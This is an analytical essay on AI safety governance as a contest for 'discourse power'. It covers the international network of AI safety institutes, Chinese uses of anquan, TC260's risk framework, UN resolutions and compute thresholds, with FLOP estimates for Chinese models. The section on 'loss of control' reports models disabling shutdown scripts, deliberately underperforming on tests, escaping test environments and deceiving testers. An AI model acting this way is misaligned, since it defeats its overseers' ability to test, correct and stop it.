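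Showing that a safety rule serves Western dominance in practice requires figures on what it costs American, Chinese and Kenyan developers, and on whether any of them lost customers because of it. Evidence of motive isn't enough, because well-intended rules can be lopsided and a government that seeks an advantage can miscalculate. Feng and colleagues, who regard the EU's AI Act as a bid for discourse power, cited an estimate that it could raise European AI companies' costs by as much as 17 per cent. If that is right, the law is expensive for Europe's own industry.

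Even if these claims are true, they do not show that the dangers are unreal. Suppose an American company finds that its model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and publicises the finding hoping for rules that will slow its rivals. Scientists in Beijing can run the same test on the same model, and the company's motives will not affect their result. Wei evidently sees no conflict between criticising Western dominance and taking the dangers seriously. In the same essay, Wei condemns the monopoly of discourse power and calls for an urgent solution to value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values.

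A danger being real also doesn't mean that the official definition of it is fair. Two governments may agree that AI should not help anyone build a biological weapon and still disagree about how much help is too much, or who should measure it.

### The San Francisco meeting

The international network of AI safety institutes is a useful test case because its members and results are public. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In its founding statement, governments promised to cooperate on safety science. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Italy and Germany had signed the statement and were potential members, but in September Washington gave the last place to Kenya, which had not signed. The other members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the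 United States.

Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted that China was absent, although it had attended the Bletchley summit. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, explained that China was not part of the network of institutes, as SFist's *President Biden to Host Global AI Safety Summit in San Francisco* (2024) reported. But the founding governments had decided who was in the network, so his explanation left open why China was not. Kenya's admission suggests that they had some freedom in choosing members.

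Raimondo said that the guest list was still open and that every country should be able to agree on the dangers of AI in nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. The American hosts later announced that scientists from governments outside the network would join the talks, but did not name the governments. France was more open, and its AI minister, Clara Chappaz, told reporters in San Francisco that "everyone will be invited" to the Paris summit three months later (San Francisco Chronicle, 2024).

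The members met on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024), a fact sheet from the agency that housed the American institute, listed what they had agreed:

- A mission statement promised a shared technical understanding of AI risks, common approaches to testing, and help for countries at every stage of development to benefit from AI.
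- Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million, mostly for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and AI-assisted fraud.
- A joint statement said that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, regularly repeated and reproducible.
- Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes reported on a first joint test of an AI model.

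Nothing on this list defined a dangerous model, set a limit on one or obliged a company to do anything.

The joint test offers the best support for premise 1. The three institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, skill in several languages, and a tendency to add claims that are not in the source text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could techniques developers use to make a model run more efficiently. A country that decides how to run a test therefore has some influence over which models pass, even if everyone agrees on the test's purpose. However, the model tested here was American, and the test covered general performance, not catastrophic dangers.

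### What CISS expected and what happened

In a preview for CISS published shortly before the meeting, Gao predicted that it would lead global governance in a new direction by setting the agenda and shaping a consensus on the topics chosen. Gao saw some benefits in this, since common principles would spare governments from duplicating one another's work and lower costs for companies that operate in several countries.

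But Gao also expected the meeting to divide the world further into camps. Western countries would form an inner circle that shared technology and test methods, while those in the outer circle would face stricter checks on their access to technology. Western standards would bind the alliance together and act as a "technical barrier" against everyone else, forcing outsiders to choose between the alliance's rules and their own development.

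Most of Gao's forecasts were specific enough to check:

| Gao's forecast, November 2024 | Outcome by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A joint declaration of principles | The members issued a mission statement and a statement on risk assessment |
| Talks on agreements with some binding force | The members announced no binding agreement |
| Steps towards compulsory red-teaming (mock attacks on a model) before release | The members published recommendations for outside testers |
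| A shared warning and response system for AI emergencies | The members announced none |
| A more tightly knit and exclusive Western-led camp | The network kept the same ten members, still without China |
| Technical barriers against outsiders | The network set no conditions for market access |
| More rival summits and symbolic declarations | Paris, New Delhi, Geneva and Shanghai all hosted large AI meetings |

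Gao was right about the network's membership but overestimated its power. The members did set the agenda, choosing synthetic content, model testing and risk assessment as their three topics. Unequal access to AI, which Xue and other Chinese authors rank much higher, received little beyond a line in the mission statement and $3.8 million from the American aid agency for its partner countries. Governments outside the network could not change these priorities, but they did not have to follow them.

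The evidence on motive is mixed. In San Francisco, Raimondo warned that advancing AI as fast as possible without thinking of the consequences "isn't the smart thing to do", TIME reported. On the same day, the Commerce Department announced a taskforce to test models for national security risks, with maintaining American leadership in AI as one of the taskforce's stated purposes. Officials can want both safety and American leadership. The taskforce was also purely American, so its purpose is weak evidence of why Kenya or Singapore joined the network.

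The network soon lost much of its American direction. The delegates met two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidency on a promise to repeal Joe Biden's main AI policy (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024, *US gathers allies to talk AI safety*).

In December 2025 the members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). About a year after the group's first meeting, the United States was no longer its chair, and its name no longer included "safety", the term that had united its members.

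American influence lasted longer in the technical work. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good testing practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the guide, which advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities, and keeping settings and scoring rules comparable. The guide builds on earlier publications, above all one from NIST. An agency that writes the first usable draft can thus keep some influence after its government has lost interest in the forum.

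Premise 1 holds in a modest form here, since later authors start from the existing text. But other members have added to that text. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, Canada's about how much testers should disclose, and France's about what to test first when money is short.

### Early Chinese safety work and the limits of naming first

Premise 2 is largely right about the vocabulary of frontier safety. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, working at Oxford, argued that superintelligence could be dangerous. Two years later, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote a paper that set out many of the field's first technical problems.

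The Shanghai report shows how widely these terms have spread. Its section on technical safety recommends scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work humans cannot easily check), mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) and tests for dangerous capabilities. All three terms are translated from English-language research. Gao's preview relies even more heavily on Western work. All 19 of its references are in English, mostly from American and European think tanks, and some of them already criticised the summits as pageantry.

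For AI governance in general, premise 2 is weaker. Li Yan directs the technology and cyber security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing. Li's *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts its account in 2017, when the UN's telecommunications agency held its first "AI for Good" summit and the Secretary-General put AI on the UN's agenda. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. China had a vote, as did the developing countries that are outside the network of institutes.

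Chinese scientists also took up the long-term dangers earlier than premise 2 might suggest. In May 2019, more than four years before Bletchley, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several partners, including Peking and Tsinghua universities, published the Beijing AI Principles. These called for continuing research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. In 2021 a group that included Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, two prominent computer scientists at Peking University, traced the security risks of highly advanced AI to models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and systems that might develop a will of their own. In 2024 *Science* published a paper on extreme AI risks by Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others.

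This work makes it hard to dismiss loss of control as a foreign idea that China merely received. It does less to overturn premise 2, because the Chinese authors mostly extended a discussion that had begun in English, and the tests governments now use to measure dangerous abilities came largely from American and British organisations.

Li credits the technical community with an ability to rise above "national and parochial interests", and so would resist treating the scientists as representatives of their countries. That view fits poorly with premise 3, which requires that the people who framed AI safety, or at least the governments that took it up, were pursuing a national lead.

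The history of the phrase "responsible AI" suggests that naming a problem first gives only limited control over it. In 2023 Zhu and Su described the Pentagon's use of the phrase as image-building in a struggle for discourse power. Yet a Chinese government committee had put "developing responsible AI" in the title of its governance principles in June 2019, eight months before the Pentagon adopted its own AI ethics principles. The Shanghai report calls the phrase the core of China's values in AI governance. Neither government coined it, and each uses it to mean different things. The Chinese principles include narrowing regional gaps and helping disadvantaged groups to adapt.

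A government keeps control of a term for longer if others depend on something else it has, such as its market, money or technology. Feng and colleagues applied this reasoning to the EU. They accepted that Europe had gained influence by regulating early, but expected it to lose that influence if its technology and industry fell behind. By the same reasoning, China could shape AI safety without having named the risks. If developers around the world build on Chinese open models, as Xue's download figures suggest many already do, the safeguards and test reports that Chinese companies publish with those models may become the ones others use.

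## Words as instruments: safety, security and the list of risks

The safeguards that Chinese companies publish with their models protect against whatever Chinese laws and standards treat as a threat to *anquan* (安全), a word that covers both "safety" and "security" in English. *Safety* usually means protection from accidents, such as a medical model recommending the wrong dose. *Security* means protection from deliberate acts, such as the theft of a model, and also covers the defence of a state. A Chinese official can use *anquan* for all of these, but a translator has to choose an English word, and English readers expect different things from an "AI safety" rule and an "AI security" rule.

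### *Anquan* in translation

*Anquan* has two English translations on the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 is the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, and the framework is its yearly catalogue of AI risks and remedies. The Chinese title and the committee's Chinese name both contain *anquan*, but the official English has "Safety" in the title and "Cybersecurity" in the name.

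Scholars don't always follow the official translation. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, translated the same phrase as "AI security governance". Their Chinese text uses the same word, *anquan*, for both the Bletchley AI Safety Summit and Xi Jinping's Global Security Initiative, a set of proposals on war and diplomacy. They also count digital sovereignty and domestically made advanced chips as part of AI *anquan*. "AI safety" can hardly cover these topics, though "AI security" can, so someone who knew only the framework's English title would not expect it to cover export controls.

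Among the risks inherent to AI, TC260's framework lists "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. An English-speaking engineer would probably call a chip embargo a trade or security problem, because it doesn't make a model more likely to hurt anyone. In Chinese it fits naturally beside faulty training data, since both threaten *anquan*, which means both safety and security. An embargo can also affect safety in the English sense, because a hospital that suddenly loses updates for its AI system may have to run a faulty version. But TC260 didn't make that argument, and described malicious foreign governments rather than a failure that a hospital might suffer.

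When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English speakers noticed a move towards crime and national security. A Chinese reader could easily miss it, because 安全 means both "safety" and "security" and the most natural translation of both names is 人工智能安全研究所.

Chinese law has made the broad meaning of "security" official. In 2014 Xi introduced a "holistic" concept of national security (总体国家安全观) that covers the economy, culture, technology and much else. It is based on political security, which means the security of Communist Party rule and the socialist system. A revised Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Zhang Linghan explained in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障* that Article 3 now places all cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership and this concept. The revision also added the law's first article on AI, which supports basic research and calls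 for ethical rules and risk monitoring.

### China's framework from 2024 to 2026

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024 to implement the initiative Xi had announced the year before. The framework divides risks into two categories. *Inherent* risks (内生, also translated as "endogenous") come from the technology itself, for example from biased algorithms or insecure computing equipment. *Application* risks come from its use. An overview by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, *AI Safety Governance Framework*, divides the application risks into four domains: networks, the real world, cognition and ethics. "Cognition" here concerns what AI leads people to read and believe.

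SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the 2025 edition added *derivative* risks (衍生), meaning AI's wider effects on society, and principles for grading how serious a risk is. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

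TC260 published the third edition on 14 September 2026. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, discussed it in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a programme on Chinese state television. Wen said that the new edition pays more attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, because what they do online now has effects in the physical world. The three categories in this edition are:

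- **Inherent risks:** These lie in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. They include invented answers, poisoned data, and models that deceive their testers or refuse instructions.
- **Application risks:** These include agents with too much access to other systems, robots that injure people, and AI that carries out cyberattacks.
- **Derivative risks:** These are effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, along with the possibility that AI escapes human control.

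The official English version translates the Chinese word for the last category in two ways. Its table of contents has "secondary" risks in the chapter that describes them and "derivative" risks in the chapter on countermeasures.

The categories matter because TC260 gives each one its own countermeasures. If invented answers are inherent to a model, its developer should reduce them. If the harm arises only when a clinic relies on the answers without checking them, the clinic is responsible for more of the work.

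An attempt to gain national advantage would likely show in the entry on unreliable safeguards, because the best-known American models are closed and many leading Chinese ones are open. TC260 first criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them. It then warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards, and that its developer cannot repair every copy already in use. A committee that wanted only to help Chinese companies would have left out the warning about open models.

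### Chen Yixin's six risks

The day before TC260 published its third edition, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, set out a different list. His ministry handles foreign espionage and political security at home. The essay appeared in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that also guided TC260's work. Gelonghui's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial site, reproduced the six risks in Chen's order:

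1. **Political security:** "Hostile forces" use fake video, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up antagonism. Chen noted that more than 500 million people in China use AI products.
2. **Cyberattacks:** AI finds software vulnerabilities and writes malicious programs faster. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. **Espionage and leaks:** Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and careless Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
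4. **Monopoly and unequal development:** "Certain countries" invoke national security to impose trade blacklists and technology controls, monopolise industry standards and build closed-source ecosystems.
5. **Social governance:** Opaque algorithms, misuse of personal data and unclear liability outpace existing laws.
6. **War:** Algorithms increasingly decide who has the initiative on the battlefield.

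*PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the essay's title as a call for a "Strong Security Barrier" around AI. "Security" is the better choice, given the author's job and the first item on the list of risks. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) goes further, rendering the political risk as a threat to the security of the country's "political regime". This wording makes clear what is being protected to readers who might take "political security" to mean honest elections.

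China Daily's English account, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), was milder in places than the Chinese essay. It kept Chen's complaint that some countries restrict access to technology in the name of national security, but dropped his references to trade blacklists, the monopoly of standards and closed-source ecosystems, as well as the names of the two American models. Foreign readers therefore missed the part of the essay closest to the discourse-power argument.

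### What each list leaves out

The *International AI Safety Report* is a useful comparison. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 governments, including China's, have nominated advisers. Its second edition, published in February 2026, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliability and loss of control, and systemic risks cover effects on jobs and human autonomy.

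| Danger | TC260's framework | Chen's six risks | International AI Safety Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | Yes | No category | Yes |
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | No category | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulated opinion | Yes, as a cognitive risk | Yes, as a threat to the political system | Yes |
| Lost jobs | Yes, since 2025 | No category | Yes |
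| Export controls and unequal development | Yes, as supply cut-offs | Yes, a category of its own | No heading |
| Surveillance | Unlawful data collection | By foreign agencies | No heading |

Even where the lists share a topic, they may be meant to protect different things. Suppose somebody posts a genuine recording of a local official taking a bribe, and an AI tool helps it reach millions of people. Under a heading such as "manipulation", a regulator would ask whether anyone deceived the audience, and nobody did. Chen's heading covers "harmful information" that inflames antagonism and threatens the political system, which a true recording could do. The same post might therefore be lawful speech under the first heading but a security threat under Chen's.

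The Chinese lists omit state surveillance, which fits a broader pattern. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Wang (2026) found that China's 2025 Action Plan calls for protecting privacy and data security but doesn't address free expression or access to information. Wang also cited an Australian study of how China uses language models for minority languages to deepen surveillance. TC260 warns developers against collecting personal data unlawfully, but this warning doesn't cover surveillance that Chinese law allows.

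However, frontier safety lists written outside China also tend to leave out government surveillance. In a safety framework published by METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates models, one developer commits to assessing four main risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Surveillance by a government that buys the model isn't among them. This omission matters less in Western countries where courts enforce other laws on privacy and policing, but a Kenyan or Indonesian official who borrows the list doesn't get that enforcement with it.

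The omission Chinese authors complain about most in lists of AI risks is unequal development. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, had separate headings for the global divide in AI research and for privacy, but the second edition has neither. A committee that considers only what powerful models can do could reasonably drop both, because unequal access isn't a capability of any model. But the omission can still hurt poor countries, because such lists influence how governments spend money.

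Countries can rank AI risks differently without planning to. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), a 2025 article from Peking University, Qi Haotian argued that judgements of a risk's seriousness are partly objective but also depend on culture, values, institutions and power. Qi found that China and the EU tend to rate data and ethical risks higher than the United States does, but considered whether testers can detect a risk to be a more technical question.

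### Three uses of "loss of control"

Most Western safety researchers use "loss of control" to describe AI systems that act against human wishes and that people cannot stop. TC260's third edition includes this meaning and cites reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and broke out of test environments into real systems. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers American researchers were describing.

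The 2025 edition also used "loss of control" to describe the spread of dangerous knowledge. China Daily quoted its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons". The danger here is that terrorists learn from an AI, even one that may be perfectly obedient. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other, because better shutdown switches won't stop a terrorist from reading weapons instructions, and deleting those instructions from the training data won't stop a model from deceiving its testers.

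A third use appears in American commentary on China. SCSP, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology, argued in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that Beijing's immediate worry is that the spread of AI could weaken the Party's command over information and social order. When Xi calls for "human control" of AI, SCSP asks whose control he means. That is a fair question, and Chen's essay supports SCSP's reading of the security ministry. But the question is less relevant to TC260's examples, since a model that disables its shutdown script has escaped its operator's control, whoever the operator is.

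Translators disagree about the stronger language as well. Qing Yuan's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in the Party journal *Qiushi* in November 2026, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during a *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发). Most English reports translated this as "intelligence explosion", the term for AI that improves itself faster and faster. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) noted that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The choice affects how technical the warning sounds but not how serious it is, because the same sentence goes on to mention a threat to human survival. TC260's preface is clearer on the mechanism and describes AI as already showing signs of accelerating, recursive self-improvement.

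### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which means help with skills, equipment and institutions. Both passed without a vote, and neither covers military AI.

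The American phrase distinguishes safety from security, which *anquan* does not. The Chinese version that Qi quotes, 安全、可靠和值得信赖, uses *anquan* for "safe" and translates "secure" as *kekao*, "reliable". A system can be reliable, meaning that it works as intended, without being secure against attack, and vice versa. *Anquan* also covers security, but the other two Chinese words describe quality, so Chinese readers don't get the separate warning about attackers that English readers do.

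The larger difference is in what each text calls on governments to do, and each raises an issue on which the other's sponsor is open to criticism. The American text calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, which makes a government's treatment of its own people part of AI safety. The Chinese text calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which brings in a government's treatment of foreign companies.

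The texts also have a good deal in common. The American resolution asks for help to close digital divides. The Chinese one builds on it and repeats its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". Washington and Beijing supported each other's drafts. A diplomat from a developing country could reasonably cite both when requesting computing power.

### The Chinese counter-vocabulary

Chinese authors use the term **overstretching national security** (泛安全化, *fan anquanhua*) to accuse Western governments of labeling ordinary technology or trade a security matter in order to restrict it. Qing applied it to governments that issued repeated rounds of export controls. In a July 2026 speech, Xi objected to stretching the concept of national security, and InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, noted that Chen's complaint about monopoly followed the same line.

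The charge of overstretching assumes that national security has proper limits and that the accuser knows them. Chen's essay makes that assumption hard to maintain. He treats online rumours, opaque algorithms and the use of foreign chatbots as matters for a security ministry, under a concept of national security that Xi designed to be all-embracing. His warning about Chinese users who send data abroad closely resembles American warnings about Chinese apps. If Washington is overstretching when it restricts a Chinese app because data might reach Beijing, it is hard to see why Beijing would be prudent to restrict an American app on similar grounds.

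The Chinese term *anquanhua* is also ambiguous. It could mean turning something into a safety matter or a security one, so it can cover both a test for dangerous biology and a chip embargo. Qing's use is precise because the essay ties the charge to export controls.

**Small circles** (小圈子) are exclusive groups of like-minded states. Qing accuses certain countries of bypassing the UN to form club-like circles that impose a single set of values and shut out the Global South. The ten-member network of AI safety institutes fits the first half of this description. But Qing also lists declarations by BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation as signs of progress, and neither group admits every country that might want to join. Speakers therefore use the phrase to condemn a group for being closed only when they already dislike its members or purpose.

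**AI for good** (智能向善) is useful largely because it is harder to object to. Almost every government can sign a text that favours good AI, but someone still has to decide what is good. Qing gives a partial answer by contrasting the individual rights that guide America and Europe with developing countries' belief that individual and public interests are united and that countries have a fair right to develop. This presents a disagreement within countries as one between them. A Ugandan journalist, for example, may want more free expression than her government wants to allow, and the contrast does not account for her view.

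The American vocabulary works in the same way. "Trustworthy" does not specify who does the trusting, and "like-minded partners" is what the members of a small circle call one another.

### When a word changes a duty

A difference in wording changes an obligation if someone must act differently because of it and someone else can enforce the change. Chinese rules on generated content clearly meet this test. Wang describes the 2023 measures on generative AI, which require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion of state power. In practice, developers must remove politically sensitive material from training data and filter their models' output. A rule that required only accurate answers would allow much of that material and might require some of it.

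The effect can spread even where no law requires it. Wang reports a study of a Ugandan chatbot built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China, although no Chinese regulator governs Ugandan users. It also softened criticism of Uganda's government, which is harder to trace to Chinese rules because they don't mention Uganda.

The label "national security" changes legal duties in the United States too, since Washington uses it to justify requiring Nvidia to get licences for its sales to China. The complaint about overstretching the concept therefore concerns a real legal effect, whatever one thinks of Chen's own use of it. Whether a computing threshold in a safety law has a similar effect depends on where legislators set it and whom it covers.

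The two UN resolutions did not pass the test. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the sponsors did not act as if they were. In January 2025, six months after supporting the call for a non-discriminatory business environment, the US government announced further limits on exports of AI and chips. China had backed the American text on human rights, yet Wang's account of surveillance in minority languages comes from a later study, published in December 2025. Using "Safety" in the framework's English title did not change any duties either, because Chinese companies work from the Chinese text.

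TC260's framework is a borderline case. Wen said on state television that it is not compulsory, but that regulators can use it to judge companies and that companies may win customers' trust by following it. If a regulator does so, a developer that relies on American chips may have to explain what it would do if the supply stopped, because TC260 listed that possibility as a risk. The item would then have an effect in China that no foreign government could veto. A published penalty or refused approval based on the framework would show that regulators had used it this way.

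## Compute thresholds and the definition of a frontier model

A developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold has duties that a developer below it does not. American and European rules have used three such thresholds.

| Rule | Compute line | Other test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | At least 10²³ FLOP | Can generate text, images or video | In force since August 2025 |
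| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can also designate models below the line | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US executive order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI diffusion rule (export control) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Closed models only | The Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025 |
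| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Where the numbers came from and what they require

The lowest threshold, 10²³, only determines which models count as general-purpose. Critics had found the EU's own definition too vague (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025), so the Commission added this threshold in its guidelines. Developers of models above it must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data (Foo, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, Reuters, 2025).

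EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, test it adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers have two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, and may argue that their model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

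Lawmakers set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). They agreed on the Act's text in late 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best-known model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice the threshold.

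The American threshold was ten times higher. Under Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, companies that trained or planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model and the results of their safety tests. The order did not explain the choice of 10²⁶, but no model released by then was known to have reached it. In Epoch AI's data, the first to reach it was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order.

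California then brought back the same threshold in a law, SB 53. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in Biden's order. All developers of such models must publish basic facts about each new one and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

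Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliated companies, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also report regularly to the state on risks from models they use internally. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but conceded that these companies might one day build dangerous models and that California might then need another law.

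New York eventually adopted almost the same rule. An earlier State Senate version of its bill combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning those trained on its outputs. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the legislature later replaced the bill's compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

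The final law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a Chinese company with users there could fall under it. The law may face a federal challenge first. Eight days before New York's governor signed the bill, Trump ordered the Justice Department to contest state AI laws, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

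### Estimating a model's compute

The rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For most recent Chinese models, N should count only the *active* parameters. These models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a few of the model's many small sub-networks process each token. The parameters in the other sub-networks do no arithmetic for that token.

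A prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The correction takes four because it involves two further calculations, each about the same size as the prediction. One passes the error back to the previous layer, and the other determines how to change each parameter.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters:

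6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives its total size as 2.8 trillion parameters, but the model card lists only 104 billion as active for any one token. Each training token therefore takes about 6.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and the model would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after roughly 16 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after roughly 160 trillion. Using the total parameter count in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 27.

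Moonshot trained its previous model, K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). If Moonshot used the same amount of data for K3, training would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold, and 4 per cent more data would have put it over. By the same calculation, K3 would have needed about ten times as much data as K2 to pass the American threshold.

The same calculation works for other leading Chinese models. The figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 come from Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance", 2026).

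| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 450 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 420 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |

These compute estimates are too low for legal purposes because the formula covers only the main training run. Developers increasingly add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. Generating the attempts and learning from them both use compute. *Kimi K2* describes a stage of this kind, along with large-scale production of synthetic training data, and the estimate of 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that model leaves out both.

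California's law explicitly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A recital in the EU's law, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A model slightly below 10²⁵ on the simple formula may therefore be above it in law. The formula also omits the extra arithmetic models do to relate distant parts of a long text to each other.

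### The argument that thresholds protect incumbents

Chinese authors who distrust compute-threshold rules have four main complaints. Compliance costs about the same regardless of how many customers a company has, so it burdens newcomers more. Leading companies design the tests that others must pass. Monitoring compute shows the leaders how far behind their rivals are. Finally, governments can later use a threshold adopted for safety to restrict exports.

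Few Chinese legal or policy scholars make this case about particular thresholds. They write more often about chips, standards and forums, and readers have to piece the argument together from several writers. Gao, for example, expected developers outside the West to face more procedures, but did not tie this to a specific FLOP threshold.

The commentator Li Yuhua makes this argument most directly in *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) ("Behind the covert battle over slowing American AI, another trap for China"), published by Huxiu in response to American executives' calls that September for slower development. Li argues that if a joint slowdown depended on model tests, compute monitoring and outside verification, existing American industry standards could become the international template and directly limit China's room to catch up.

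Li also warned that leading companies could make their own level of spending a condition of entry for later competitors. Large companies can afford big safety teams and constant audits, but those costs might stop a start-up before it reaches the frontier. Li attributed this worry to David Sacks, an American investor and adviser to Trump, and was referring to American start-ups, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on a national motive.

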